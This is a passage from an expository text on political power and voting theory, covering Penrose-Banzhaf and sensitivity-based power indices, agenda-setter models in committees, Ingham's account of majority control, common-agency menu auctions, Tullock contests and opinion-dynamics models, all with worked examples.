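Besides its weighted vote, every member of the Council had a veto until the end of 1965, and a compromise reached in 1966 gave each an informal one when its vital interests were at stake. According to Koenig and Braeuninger (1998), member states kept this power until the mid-1980s. So Luxembourg could block proposals it strongly opposed for much of the time in which it is supposed to have been powerless.

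If every member has a veto, each can force a proposal to fail but not to pass, a power Wang calls adverse determination. A government that wants a new policy still needs the other five to agree. It may use its veto to bargain for changes to a proposal, but the others can refuse and leave things as they are. A veto therefore secures only the status quo, which the member using it doesn't get to choose.

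The indices measure this guarantee poorly. When all six members must agree, Germany is decisive only if the other five vote yes, so its Penrose-Banzhaf index falls from 10/32 to 1/32, even though Germany can now block any proposal it dislikes. The index falls because it assumes that members vote at random, in which case the other five would rarely all vote yes.

Some bodies give only certain members a veto. A resolution of the United Nations Security Council needs the votes of nine of its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Napel notes that, if we ignore abstentions, this is the same as giving each permanent member seven votes and every other member one, and requiring 39 votes to pass a resolution. If one permanent member votes against, the others have only 38 votes between them. But a permanent member that wants a resolution passed needs the votes of the other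 four and of at least four more members.

### Powerful or lucky

In a 1980 article, the political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. A voter may get the result she wants because of her own vote, or because enough other people happen to want it too. The economists Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano distinguish *success*, when the result matches a member's vote, from *decisiveness*, when the result also depends on that vote. How often a member is successful or decisive depends on both the voting rule and how everyone tends to vote.

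If the Council's members vote at random, Germany is decisive in 10 cases out of 32, and it always gets its way in those. In the other 22, its vote makes no difference, but it agrees with the result half the time. Its chance of success is therefore

$$\frac{10}{32}+\frac12\cdot\frac{22}{32}=\frac{21}{32}\approx 66\%.$$

Belgium succeeds 59 percent of the time and Luxembourg 50 percent. When voting is random, a voter's success rate equals one half plus half its Penrose-Banzhaf index.

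Barry defined a person's luck as her chance of getting what she wants without trying, and her decisiveness as the amount by which trying improves that chance. Germany's luck is 16/32 and its decisiveness is 5/32. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Barry's measure of decisiveness is half the Penrose-Banzhaf index, although he dismissed Banzhaf's version as a gimmick.

When members' interests are related, how often a member gets its way can differ from how much power it has. Suppose the three large states always agree, and Luxembourg always wants what they want. The large states together have the 12 votes needed to pass a proposal, and the others have only five, so the large states decide every outcome. Luxembourg always gets its way, though its vote never changes the result. If Belgium always wants the opposite, it loses every time, even though its power index is higher than Luxembourg's.

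As long as these interests last, Luxembourg gets what it wants and is better off than Belgium. But it doesn't steer the Council, which would go on making the same decisions if Luxembourg's government changed its mind.

### Leaving out preferences and procedure

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected in the 1990s that we can learn little from the indices about how the European Union makes decisions, because they leave out what governments want, the procedures they follow and the strategies they use. They later called for a moratorium on studies that apply the indices to the EU.

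An invented example shows how much preferences could matter. Suppose the six original members differ only in how much European integration they want. The Netherlands wants the most, followed by Belgium, Luxembourg, Germany, Italy and France, and each proposal wins the support of every member down to some point on this list. A proposal that Germany supports but Italy doesn't has nine votes, and Italy's support brings it to 13. The result therefore always matches Italy's vote, even though France has as many votes and the same score on both indices.

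Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices ignore preferences deliberately, because people who design a constitution should judge the rule from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing rules without knowing who will benefit from them. Elections change governments, and governments that disagree about one subject, as Britain and Spain might about fishing, may agree about another. They also argue that the power a member gets from the rule is a benchmark for judging how much more or less power it has in practice. As for procedure, when several bodies must all approve a law, we can represent them by combining their voting rules into one larger rule.

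This is a good defence of the indices as tools for comparing constitutions, and researchers still use them for that purpose. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026) found that different voting thresholds could raise the share of winning groups from 13.2 to 20.8 percent while changing no member's Shapley-Shubik index by as much as 3.5 percent. The present Council could therefore make laws easier to pass with little effect on how power is shared. But the defence doesn't make the indices good at predicting particular decisions, and Napel accepts that they may help little with that.

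In 1999, Bernard Steunenberg and co-authors tried to include preferences and procedure in the measurement of power. They placed policies and governments' ideal policies on a scale, worked out the equilibrium outcome for many combinations of preferences, and counted a government as more powerful if the outcome was closer to its ideal on average. Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, object that this measures success rather than power. They give the example of a group of boys who vote each afternoon on whether to do what their leader suggests. The leader's little brother comes along but has no vote. Because the brothers have similar tastes, he usually likes the result better than the boys who vote, so this measure would count him as more powerful than them.

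The problem can disappear when members' preferences are not related in this way. Felsenthal and Machover proved that if preferences are independent, every policy is equally likely to be favoured, and the set of policies is symmetric, then this measure is a constant multiple of the Penrose-Banzhaf index. In that case, members differ in success only because they differ in power.

### Power as sensitivity

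Napel and Widgrén propose to measure instead how far the equilibrium outcome moves when one player's preferences change. If $\lambda_i$ is player $i$'s ideal point and $x^*$ is the equilibrium outcome, her power in a given situation is

$$\frac{\partial x^*(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n)}{\partial\lambda_i}.$$

All the players may respond to the change, so this differs from counting decisive votes, which holds the other votes fixed.

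Suppose three people choose a number between 0 and 1 by simple majority, and their ideals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The outcome is 0.5, because a majority would reject any move away from it. If the person in the middle changes her ideal to 0.6, the outcome becomes 0.6, so her power is 1. If the first person's ideal rises from 0.2 to 0.3 instead, the outcome stays at 0.5, so his power is 0.

Napel and Widgrén also work out a case with five voters and an official who controls the agenda. The official makes one proposal, which needs four votes, and if it fails the outcome stays at 0. Each voter accepts a proposal if it is at least as close to her ideal as 0 is, so a voter with an ideal of 0.3 accepts anything up to 0.6. If the voters' ideals are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the official's is 0.8, the official can do without the voter at 0.1 but needs the one at 0.3, so the official proposes 0.6.

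If that voter's ideal rises to 0.31, the official can propose 0.62. The outcome moves twice as far as her ideal did, so her power is 2. A small change in the official's ideal doesn't affect the outcome, so the official's power is zero. But if the official's ideal were 0.5, the official would propose 0.5. The official's power would then be 1, and every voter's would be zero. When all the ideals are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the official's power averages 0.625 and each voter's averages 0.15.

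The voter at 0.3 has the highest score in the first case, but she does not steer the outcome, because she wants 0.3 and gets 0.6, which is no better for her than the proposal failing. To get 0.3, she would have to convince the official that she would reject anything higher, as a voter with an ideal of 0.15 would. The middle member of the group of three comes closer to steering, since the outcome matches her ideal whenever that ideal is between 0.2 and 0.9. But she can't guarantee this, because the other two could outvote her if they agreed on something else. So the measure captures influence that remains after others respond, and a high score doesn't show that a player can reach her target.

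In 2005, Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler made the more basic objection that a measure based on players' preferences and strategies can't describe power as a general ability. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* responds to it. The example of the five voters shows why the objection is serious. If the voter at 0.1 changed his ideal to 0.35, the official would need his vote instead and would propose 0.7. The power of the voter at 0.3 would fall from 2 to zero, although neither the rules nor her own preferences had changed.

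## Committees: does the agenda setter steer, or do the majorities?

Power indices measure what members can do about a proposal once it comes to a vote. Somebody first has to choose the proposals and the order of voting. This *agenda setter* can have a large effect on the outcome even if she has no vote.

Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo sit on a committee that chooses one of three options by majority vote:

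| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | A | B | C |
| **Ben** | B | C | A |
| **Cleo** | C | A | B |

Ada and Cleo prefer A to B, Ada and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each member's own ranking is consistent. Whatever the committee chooses, two members would both prefer the same alternative. The committee therefore has no *Condorcet winner*, an option that no majority would exchange for another.

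A chair without a vote sets the order. The members vote on two of the options, and then on the winner against the third.

| Order of votes | Result if members vote their preference each time | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **B against C, then the winner against A** | A | C |
| **A against C, then the winner against B** | B | A |
| **A against B, then the winner against C** | C | B |

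In the first order, members who don't look ahead choose B over C and then A over B. Members who look ahead see that B would lose to A in the second vote, whereas C would beat A, so they treat the first vote as a choice between A and C. Ben therefore votes for C, although he prefers B, and C wins. In the second order, members who look ahead treat the first vote as a choice between A and B, so Cleo votes for A against her favourite, and A wins.

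A chair who wants A can therefore get it from either kind of member, and she could also have got B or C. But she has to know which kind she has, because if she picks the first order and the members look ahead, she gets C.

The chair can't force any of these results, because any two members who agree on an option can carry it through both votes, whatever the order. In the second order, Ben and Cleo both prefer C to A, the eventual winner, and they could get C by voting for it twice. But once C had beaten A, Ben would rather switch to B, and Ada would vote with him. Ben can't bind himself to vote for C again, so Cleo votes for A in the first vote to avoid B, her last choice, and the chair gets A.

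### From any policy to any other

Cycles don't arise when options differ in only one respect, such as a tax rate, and each member prefers options closer to her ideal. The middle member's ideal is then a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option in a majority vote. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, contrasts this with decisions in which policies differ in several respects, such as dividing a budget among three purposes. If members tend to like compromises, such decisions almost never have a Condorcet winner, and where one exists, an arbitrarily small change in members' preferences can remove it.

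In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved how far such cycles extend. Suppose that policies are points in a space of at least two dimensions, and that each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. If there is no Condorcet winner, then for any two policies $x$ and $y$ there is a chain

$$x=a_0,\ a_1,\ \dots,\ a_K=y$$

in which a majority prefers each policy to the one before it. A chair can therefore lead the voters from any policy to any other, even to one that is far from everybody's ideal. She needs to know their preferences, to have time for enough votes, and to be the only person making proposals. The voters must also compare only the two policies in front of them, without asking what will come next.

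The theorem describes what majorities prefer, and it doesn't imply that committees will wander in this way. Ingham distinguishes a cycle in preferences, like that of Ada, Ben and Cleo, from a committee that keeps changing its decision. In laboratory experiments where researchers gave subjects preferences without a Condorcet winner, the groups still tended to reach stable decisions. The majorities that the theorems describe existed in these experiments too, although the political theorist Gerry Mackie took the stable decisions as evidence against the theorems.

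To see what happens when voters look ahead, we can add an option D, which is the same as C except that it includes a perk for the chair. Every member ranks D just below C:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada** | A | B | C | D |
| **Ben** | B | C | D | A |
| **Cleo** | C | D | A | B |
| **The chair** | D | A | B | C |

The committee starts with C, which stays in place unless the members replace it. If they don't look ahead, the chair can propose B, then A, then D, and each proposal wins. She ends up with D, her favourite, although all three members preferred C.

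In 1984, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that this fails if the members look ahead and the chair must announce her whole list of proposals in advance. Policy X *covers* policy Y if a majority prefers X to Y and every policy that beats X also beats Y. C covers D because every member prefers C to D, and B, the only policy that beats C, also beats D. Shepsle and Weingast proved that the chair can get only policies that the starting point doesn't cover. Here her best result is A, which she gets by proposing A first and B second.

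The fixed list constrains the chair as much as the voters' foresight does. Work by Nicholas Miller in 1977 implies that a chair who can commit to a branching plan, in which later proposals depend on earlier votes, can reach any policy at the end of a majority chain, even if the voters look ahead. So she could still get D by committing to such a plan.

The influence of a chair who can make only one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, like the official who faced five voters, depends on how much voters dislike what happens if they reject it. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this case in the late 1970s. Suppose a school board wants to spend as much as possible and the voter in the middle would like to spend 40. She will accept nearly 80 if rejection means spending zero, and nearly 50 if it means spending 30. If rejection means spending 40, she will accept nothing higher.

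### A chair who decides as she goes

Real chairs often decide what to propose next after seeing the last vote. This gives them more flexibility, but they can't commit to a plan. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) examines which effect is larger, using a model with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the chair proposes a policy and the committee votes between it and the current policy. The winner becomes the current policy for the next round, and the committee carries out whichever policy is in place at the end. All the voters consider later rounds when they vote.

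Let $\phi(x)$ be the chair's favourite among $x$ itself and the policies that a majority prefers to $x$. Ali and colleagues prove that, with finitely many policies and no ties in anyone's ranking, a game of $T$ rounds that starts at $x_0$ always ends at

$$\phi^T(x_0),$$

which means applying $\phi$ to the starting point $T$ times. In the committee's case, $\phi$ takes C to B, B to A, and A to D. Three rounds are therefore enough for the chair to get D, and we can check this by working backwards:

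1. If A is in place in the last round, the chair proposes D, and Ben and Cleo vote for it.
2. If B is in place in the second round, she proposes A. Accepting A leads to D, and rejecting it leads to A, because she would propose A again in the last round. Ben and Cleo prefer D to A, so they accept.
3. In the first round, C is in place and she proposes B. Accepting B leads to D. Rejecting it leaves C in place with two rounds to go, which leads to A. Ben and Cleo accept again.

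These proposals would also have worked on members who didn't look ahead. This time, Ben and Cleo support them because they know the proposals lead to D, and because the chair would otherwise get the committee to A, which both like less. They vote for this path at every step, even though they prefer C to D.

Dividing money produces an even starker result. Suppose that the members start with $100 between them, that they can't split a dollar, and that each votes for a proposal only if it will leave her with more in the end. With three rounds, the chair can make these proposals:

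| | Chair | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | $0 | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| **First proposal** | $48 | $21 | $31 | $0 |
| **Second proposal** | $77 | $22 | $0 | $1 |
| **Third proposal** | $97 | $0 | $1 | $2 |

Ben and Cleo vote for all three proposals. Cleo supports the first, which would take all her money, because she would end up with $2 after the remaining two rounds if it passes, but only $1 if it fails. She and Ben have enough votes to keep their combined $80 by rejecting every proposal, but in the last round the chair would offer Ben $31, a dollar more than he would have if he voted with Cleo to reject it.

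So the chair still has no guarantee in the strict sense. The only policy she can force is the one already in place, by never proposing anything else, and any two members can force that too. Ali and colleagues call her "effectively a dictator", but her power depends on the members being unable to vote as a bloc. Ali and colleagues leave open how much voting blocs would reduce that power.

### How much depends on the condition

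The members' preferences make the problem *manipulable* if, for every policy other than the chair's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer to it. Given enough rounds, the chair gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. In a manipulable problem with a finite number of policies, n, she needs at most n − 1 rounds.

This condition is demanding. If three members rank three options at random, it holds only about 34 percent of the time. About 31 of those 34 percentage points are cases where the chair's favourite would beat both other options anyway, so she needs no special skill to get it. The remaining three are cases with a helpful cycle. When a committee faces only a few separate options, the chair can therefore seldom use the theorem to get much that the majority wouldn't have given her.

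The condition is much easier to satisfy when policies vary continuously. Ali and colleagues find that the number of dimensions matters a great deal if everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal:

- With one dimension, the chair can't improve on any policy that lies between her own ideal and that of the voter in the middle.
- With two, the condition fails whenever her ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals enclose.
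- With three or more, it holds for almost every arrangement of ideals, even if the voters nearly agree with each other and the chair wants something very different.

In three dimensions, the chair can move a policy at right angles to the direction of her ideal and leave it almost as close to that ideal as before. Unless the ideals line up in an unusual way, a majority will prefer some such move, and she can combine it with a small step towards what she wants. A chair who is stuck on a one- or two-dimensional question can therefore gain by tying it to another, even one already settled to her liking.

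These steps may be very small, though. The number of rounds the proof requires is the chair's largest possible total gain divided by the smallest gain she can be sure of in one round. If the voters nearly agree, that guaranteed gain may be tiny, and a chair with a few days before a deadline could run out of time.

The process is faster when the members are dividing money, or anything else the chair can move freely between them. Ali and colleagues show that if a proposal needs $q$ of $n$ votes, she needs at most $n/(n-q)$ rounds, rounded up. Three rounds are enough for any rule that requires no more than two thirds of the votes, but a committee of ten that requires nine votes could take ten rounds. A member with a veto can stop the chair altogether, since nobody can take that member's share without the member's consent.

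Commitment matters when the condition fails. Suppose all three members rank A first. After A, Ada prefers D, then B, then C; Ben prefers B, then C, then D; and Cleo prefers C, then D, then B. The committee starts with C, and the chair still wants D most and A next. If she decides as she goes, she gets A, because everyone knows she would rather propose A in the last round than leave C in place. If she could bind herself to propose D first and B second, Ada and Cleo would accept D to avoid B. She gains by ruling out A, the members' first choice, as the driver in Chicken gains by throwing away her steering wheel.

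A deadline also gives the chair some ability to commit, because she can't revise the last proposal. In the committee that wanted to keep C rather than give the chair a perk, more rounds help her until the number becomes unlimited:

| Rounds | Policy in the end |
|---|---|
| **1** | B |
| **2** | A |
| **3 or more, with a known limit** | D |
| **No limit** | B |

If the chair can always make another proposal, the members will accept B but refuse to move on to A, because they know she would follow A with D, which Ada and Ben like less than B. A chair with no deadline therefore has a reason to set one.

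### What chairs achieve in practice

Some evidence from the United States Congress suggests that control over the agenda is valuable. Ali and colleagues cite Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, who found that committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy, and Alexander Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with authority over procedure. Neither finding shows that chairs get their favourite policies, because a chair who could only make take-it-or-leave-it offers would also have more influence than her colleagues, and donors would still want her goodwill.

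Bills that never reach a vote leave no record of how members would have voted. American University's *SPA Professor Examines Agenda Control in House and Senate* describes political scientist Andrew Ballard's attempt to estimate those votes. Such estimates could help show whether leaders are holding back bills that a majority would have passed. To test the stronger theory, we would also need to know what the chair wanted most, what would have happened without her proposals, and whether other members could make their own proposals.

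### Several majorities in control at once

The political scientist William Riker drew a different conclusion from cycles in a 1982 book. He argued that "the will of the majority" often refers to nothing, so the people can't rule by having their will carried out. Ada, Ben and Cleo seem to illustrate this, since whichever option they choose, a majority of them prefers another.

Sean Ingham's answer, in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* (2016), starts from the idea that control depends on what would happen if someone wanted a particular outcome, whether or not they do. He describes an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank at will but has no opinion about monetary policy. The autocrat still has control, because if he did want a particular policy, the banker would adopt it to keep his job.

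We can apply the same test to a group. A majority controls a choice among certain options if the committee would choose whichever option all the majority's members wanted. Ada and Ben pass this test when every option comes to a vote, because if both wanted A most, they would vote for it each time and it would win. The same is true for B and C. Ben and Cleo also pass, as do Ada and Cleo.

Ingham argues in *Rule by Multiple Majorities* that several overlapping majorities can have control in this way at the same time. They don't conflict, because any two majorities of the same committee share at least one member. For Ada and Ben to want A above all while Ben and Cleo want C above all, Ben would have to want both above all, which is impossible. Two groups without a common member could not both have such control, because they could want different outcomes.

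A majority can therefore have control and still be unhappy with the result. Ben and Cleo both prefer C to A, but C isn't the first choice of both, so their control doesn't ensure that they get it. A group of 101 people has $2^{100}$ different majorities, and each can pass the test even if its members have never agreed about anything.

Under this definition, the chair and the majorities can also both control the same decision. In the committee with three options, all of which come to a vote, the chair gets whichever option she wants, given the members' preferences. Her control depends on the members disagreeing. If Ada and Ben came to agree on A, it would win in every voting order, and she would lose that control. Each majority's control would be visible only if its members agreed in this way.

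But the majorities lose much of their control if the chair can keep options off the agenda. Suppose all three members rank A first, D second, C third and B last. C is in place, and the chair wants D. She proposes D, which everyone prefers to C, and never offers A. The members can't get A even though they all want it most, and they control only whether to keep C.

Most citizens don't vote on policies, and elections don't automatically give them control over policy. Ingham imagines a rule under which an incumbent leaves office only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all come up six. Voters could remove the incumbent, which is all that Riker's theory requires, but the chance would be so small that nobody in office would need to worry about what voters want. In another example, voters can reliably dismiss any politician, but every candidate belongs to the same privileged class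 and favours the same policies, so voters' choice of who governs has no effect on what the government does.

Elections give majorities control over policy only if politicians respond to what voters would do. In *Social Choice and Popular Control*, Ingham (2016) gives a simple model in which this happens even when incumbents only redistribute benefits among citizens, so that some majority would always prefer a different distribution. Ingham accepts that politicians may manipulate opinion, as Schumpeter claimed, but argues that the people can still rule as long as no person or group dominates public opinion. He thinks such dominance is unlikely where political competition is genuine.

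### When a change of mind backfires

Pettit argues that a people can control its government without having a single will, by making some policies unthinkable. In his model, public debate gradually produces norms that everyone accepts, and the government may not choose a policy that violates any of them. Ingham points out that this doesn't ensure that anyone finds the chosen policy acceptable. Each citizen may hold a norm that condemns it, but if those norms all differ, none of them restricts the government.

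Ingham also shows that the government can respond to citizens in a perverse way. Suppose there are two citizens and three policies, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Four norms are in play, and each permits certain policies:

- Efficiency permits all three.
- Fair equality of opportunity permits $x$ and $y$.
- Meritocracy permits only $y$.
- The difference principle, John Rawls's rule that inequalities should benefit the worst off, permits only $x$.

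The government likes $z$ best, then $x$, then $y$. The second citizen then changes her mind:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **First citizen accepts** | Efficiency, fair opportunity | Efficiency, fair opportunity |
| **Second citizen accepts** | Efficiency, fair opportunity, meritocracy | Efficiency, difference principle |
| **Norms they share** | Efficiency, fair opportunity | Efficiency |
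| **Policies the government may choose** | $x$, $y$ | $x$, $y$, $z$ |
| **Government's choice** | $x$ | $z$ |

The government first chooses $x$, which the second citizen finds unacceptable. She then comes to think that $x$ is the only acceptable policy, but her influence works against her, because this change leads the government to abandon $x$ for $z$, which she rejected before and still rejects.

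In this example, the government could have stayed with $x$ without breaking any shared norm. So Ingham asks whether a further rule could always prevent such reversals. He says a citizen has a reason for $x$ over $y$ if she accepts a norm that permits $x$ but not $y$. His rule of *positive responsiveness* lets the government move from $x$ to $y$ only if some citizen has gained a reason for $y$ over $x$ or lost a reason for $x$ over $y$.

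His theorem is that if there are at least three policies, a government can obey both this rule and all the shared norms in every case only if one citizen is a dictator. Whatever norms she accepts, the government always chooses a policy that all of them permit, even if everyone else rejects it. The proof turns the problem into one about voting:

1. Take any set of rankings, and translate each into norms. A citizen who ranks $x$ first, $y$ second and $z$ third accepts a norm that permits only $x$, one that permits $x$ and $y$, and one that permits everything.
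2. If everyone ranks $x$ first, they all accept the norm that permits only $x$, so the government has to choose it. Every policy can therefore win.
3. Suppose one citizen misreports her ranking and this moves the choice from $x$ to $y$. By positive responsiveness, her true ranking can't place $y$ above $x$, so she hasn't gained.
4. The government's choices therefore amount to a voting rule under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a well-known result from the 1970s, says that any such rule with at least three possible winners has a dictator. A short further argument shows that she is also a dictator when citizens' norms don't come from rankings.

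Ingham doesn't think this refutes Pettit. If one of the requirements has to be dropped, he would drop positive responsiveness, which he finds less compelling than equality or obedience to shared norms. He also suggests that control might depend on things other than which norms people accept, such as how strongly they prefer one policy to another.

One can also question how the model counts agreement. After the second citizen changes her mind, both citizens still reject $z$, but for different reasons, so no shared norm rules it out. We could instead say that each citizen also accepts the weaker norms that follow from her own, so that anyone who thinks only $x$ is permissible also accepts the norm "$x$ or $y$". Both citizens would then share that norm, and the government could not choose $z$.

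With this change, the theorem no longer holds. A government could choose whichever policy the most citizens find acceptable, and break ties in a fixed order. It would never violate a shared norm, it would move from $x$ to $y$ only if somebody had stopped accepting $x$ or started accepting $y$, and there would be no dictator. However, this is a weaker form of responsiveness. A citizen who rejects both $x$ and $y$ would count as having a reason for each over the other, so when she stops accepting $x$, the government may move to a policy she likes no better.

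## Rivals who act through others

A government may also respond to money. Suppose an official chooses a policy on a numerical scale and prefers 0, while Ada wants 10 and Ben wants −10. Neither can set the policy, so each promises the official payments that depend on the policy chosen. Ada and Ben are *principals*, people who try to get an outcome through another agent's choice. Economists call this arrangement *common agency* because both principals rely on the same agent. Unlike a mediator who pays learning agents, each principal must account for the other's payments.

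In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) study a model in which each principal offers a decision-maker a list of payments, one for each possible decision. The principals make their offers at the same time and know one another's preferences. The decision-maker then chooses the decision that brings the most money after subtracting what it costs them personally. The model covers construction firms that bid for parts of a government project, diners who tip a waiter for faster service, and companies that offer a regulator a well-paid job later.

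Such a game can have many equilibria, some of them wasteful. In Bernheim and Whinston's example, a seller has two pieces of an object and two bidders, here called Ada and Ben.

| | First piece | Second piece | Both pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worth to Ada** | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| **Worth to Ben** | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The best division gives Ada the first piece and Ben the second, for a total value of 12. But suppose each offers 7 for both pieces and nothing for either piece alone. If the seller sells both to Ada, the total value is 8, yet neither bidder can gain by changing their own offers. Because Ada has offered nothing for the first piece alone, Ben would have to pay at least 7 to get just the second, which is worth only 6 to him.

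Bernheim and Whinston therefore concentrate on *truthful* equilibria, in which a principal's offers for any two decisions differ by as much as the decisions differ in value to her. They prove that the decision in such an equilibrium is always the one worth the most to the principals and the decision-maker combined.

### The policy as a weighted average

To apply this to the official, suppose that each person's loss, in money, is a weight times the squared distance between the policy and that person's ideal. The official's weight is 1, and Ada's and Ben's are 2 each. With truthful offers, the official in effect chooses the policy $x$ that minimises the three losses together:

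$$x^2+2(x-10)^2+2(x+10)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $5x=20-20$, so the policy is 0. In general, if person $i$ has the ideal $a_i$ and the weight $w_i$, the policy is the weighted average

$$x^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

| Change | Policy |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0 |
| **Ben withdraws** | 6.67 |
| **Ada's weight rises by 10 percent, to 2.2** | 0.38 |
| **Ada's ideal rises from 10 to 11** | 0.40 |
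| **Ada's and Ben's weights both rise tenfold** | 0 |

Ada and Ben each have a power of 0.4 by Napel and Widgrén's measure of sensitivity, and the official has 0.2. Yet the official is the only one who gets the policy they want.

The official also gets paid for it. Bernheim and Whinston show that in any equilibrium, the official must have an equally good alternative for which Ada would pay nothing, because otherwise she could lower all her offers without changing the decision. The same holds for Ben. We can use this to find the payments:

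1. Suppose Ada offers $k-2(x-10)^2$ and Ben offers $k-2(x+10)^2$, except that neither ever offers less than zero.
2. If the policy is 0, each pays $k-200$, so the official gets $2k-400$.
3. The official's best policy without Ada's money is −6.67. Ben then pays $k-22.2$, and the official loses 44.4 from the policy, which leaves $k-66.7$.
4. These two amounts must be equal, so $k$ is about 333, and each principal pays about 133.

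The official therefore collects 267 for choosing a policy that both principals could have had without paying. To see why they pay anyway, suppose each first decides whether to make any offers, then learns what the other has decided. The table shows their payoffs, with Ada's first, counting the payments and the losses from the policy.

| | Ben makes offers | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada makes offers** | −333, −333 | −67, −556 |
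| **Ada stays out** | −556, −67 | −200, −200 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both make offers, although both would prefer that neither did.

Given Ben's equilibrium offers, Ada could get the policy she wants most by promising about 367 for it. But that is more than the 333 she loses now, and Ben might have offered more if he had expected her to do this. So her ability to buy a particular policy depends on Ben's offers, and in equilibrium it isn't worth using.

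### Threats instead of payments

Principals can also get their way by threatening to withhold something. In one economic model, rival great powers each control inputs that other countries' industries need, and threaten to cut off any country that refuses their demands. A great power may demand money, or demand that the country buy more from it and less from its rival. The great powers in the model accommodate each other if they care mostly about profit, but try to contain each other if they strongly desire power for its own sake.

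One great power's leverage over a country can depend on whether the country also has access to the other power. Suppose a country earns 12 with both powers' inputs, 10 with only one power's, and nothing with neither. If one power cut it off, it would still earn 10, so neither can demand more than 2. If one power disappeared, the other could demand up to 10. A power that gets the country to abandon its rival's inputs may therefore increase what it can demand later.

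Suppose instead that each input is useless without the other, so the country earns 12 with both and nothing with one. Either power alone can destroy everything the country earns, but together they can't extract more than 12. If each demands 7, the country is better off refusing both, and neither power gets anything.

### Spending to win a prize

A compromise isn't possible if Ada and Ben want a licence that only one of them can have. In a *Tullock contest*, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each spends money to improve the odds and doesn't get it back. If Ada spends $x$ and Ben spends $y$, her chance of winning is $x/(x+y)$. If the prize is worth $V$ to each, her expected gain is

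$$\frac{x}{x+y}V-x.$$

Spending a little more is worthwhile as long as it raises the expected prize by more than it costs. At her best reply, the two are equal:

$$\frac{y}{(x+y)^2}V=1.$$

The same condition holds for Ben with $x$ and $y$ exchanged, so the two spend the same amount, $x=y=V/4$. If the licence is worth 100, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning. Together they spend half the value of the licence, though they would have had the same odds by spending 1 each.

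Each of them still has considerable influence. If Ben stopped spending, Ada would be certain to win. If she instead spent 10 percent more, her chance would rise from 50 to 52.4 percent, but she would spend an extra 2.5 to gain about 2.4 on average. The waste grows with the number of equal rivals. With ten of them, each spends 9, so together they spend 90 percent of the prize's value.

Commitment doesn't help Ada here, although it helps a driver in Chicken. Suppose she spends $x$ first and Ben sees it. If $x$ is no more than $V$, his best reply is to spend $\sqrt{Vx}-x$. Ada's expected gain is also $\sqrt{Vx}-x$, which is largest when $x=V/4$, the amount she would have spent anyway. She could make Ben give up by spending 100 in advance, but that is the full value of the licence.

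### A contested public

Campaigns and advertisers often have to influence many people who also influence one another. In a common model, each person's opinion is a number, and most people repeatedly replace theirs with an average of other people's. A few never change their opinions.

Suppose Ada, Cleo, Dan and Ben form a line, in that order. Ada's opinion stays at 10 and Ben's stays at 0. In every round, Cleo moves to the average of Ada's and Dan's opinions, and Dan moves to the average of Cleo's and Ben's. Even if Cleo starts with Ben's opinion and Dan starts with Ada's, both soon settle between 0 and 10.

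| Round | Ada | Cleo | Dan | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **1** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **3** | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **4** | 10 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 0 |
| **In the long run** | 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 |

Cleo's and Dan's starting opinions don't affect their final ones. If only Ada were stubborn, Cleo, Dan and Ben would all eventually agree with her. She would then steer the whole group, since she could have brought it to any other position by taking that position herself. Ben can prevent this just by refusing to change his opinion.

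Ada could respond by exaggerating. Cleo's and Dan's average opinion is halfway between Ada's and Ben's positions, so if Ada wants it to be 8 and Ben stays at 0, she should declare 16. If the scale only runs from 0 to 10, she declares 10. Ben wants the average to be 2, so he would like to declare −6, but the lowest he can declare is 0. Both push as hard as they can, like two equally strong machines heating and cooling the same room, and the average stays at 5.

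The *Friedkin-Johnsen model* also allows people to be partly stubborn. If person $i$ has the stubbornness $\theta_i$, between 0 and 1, and gives the weight $w_{ij}$ to person $j$, then her opinion changes according to

$$y_i(t+1)=(1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j(t)+\theta_i\,y_i(0).$$

In every round, a stubborn person mixes what she hears with the opinion she started with. If everyone can influence everyone else through the network, directly or indirectly, and at least one person is stubborn, each final opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn people's starting opinions.

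In *Social Power Games for Parallel Friedkin-Johnsen Models*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) treat stubbornness as a choice. Each player wants to maximize her *social power*, the weight her starting opinion carries in everyone's final opinions. In a single discussion, her best strategy is to be as stubborn as the game allows, whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to be as stubborn as possible.

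We can see what this does in the simplest case, where everyone gives equal weight to everybody's current opinion, including their own. The group's final average is then

$$\frac{\sum_i\theta_i\,y_i(0)}{\sum_i\theta_i}.$$

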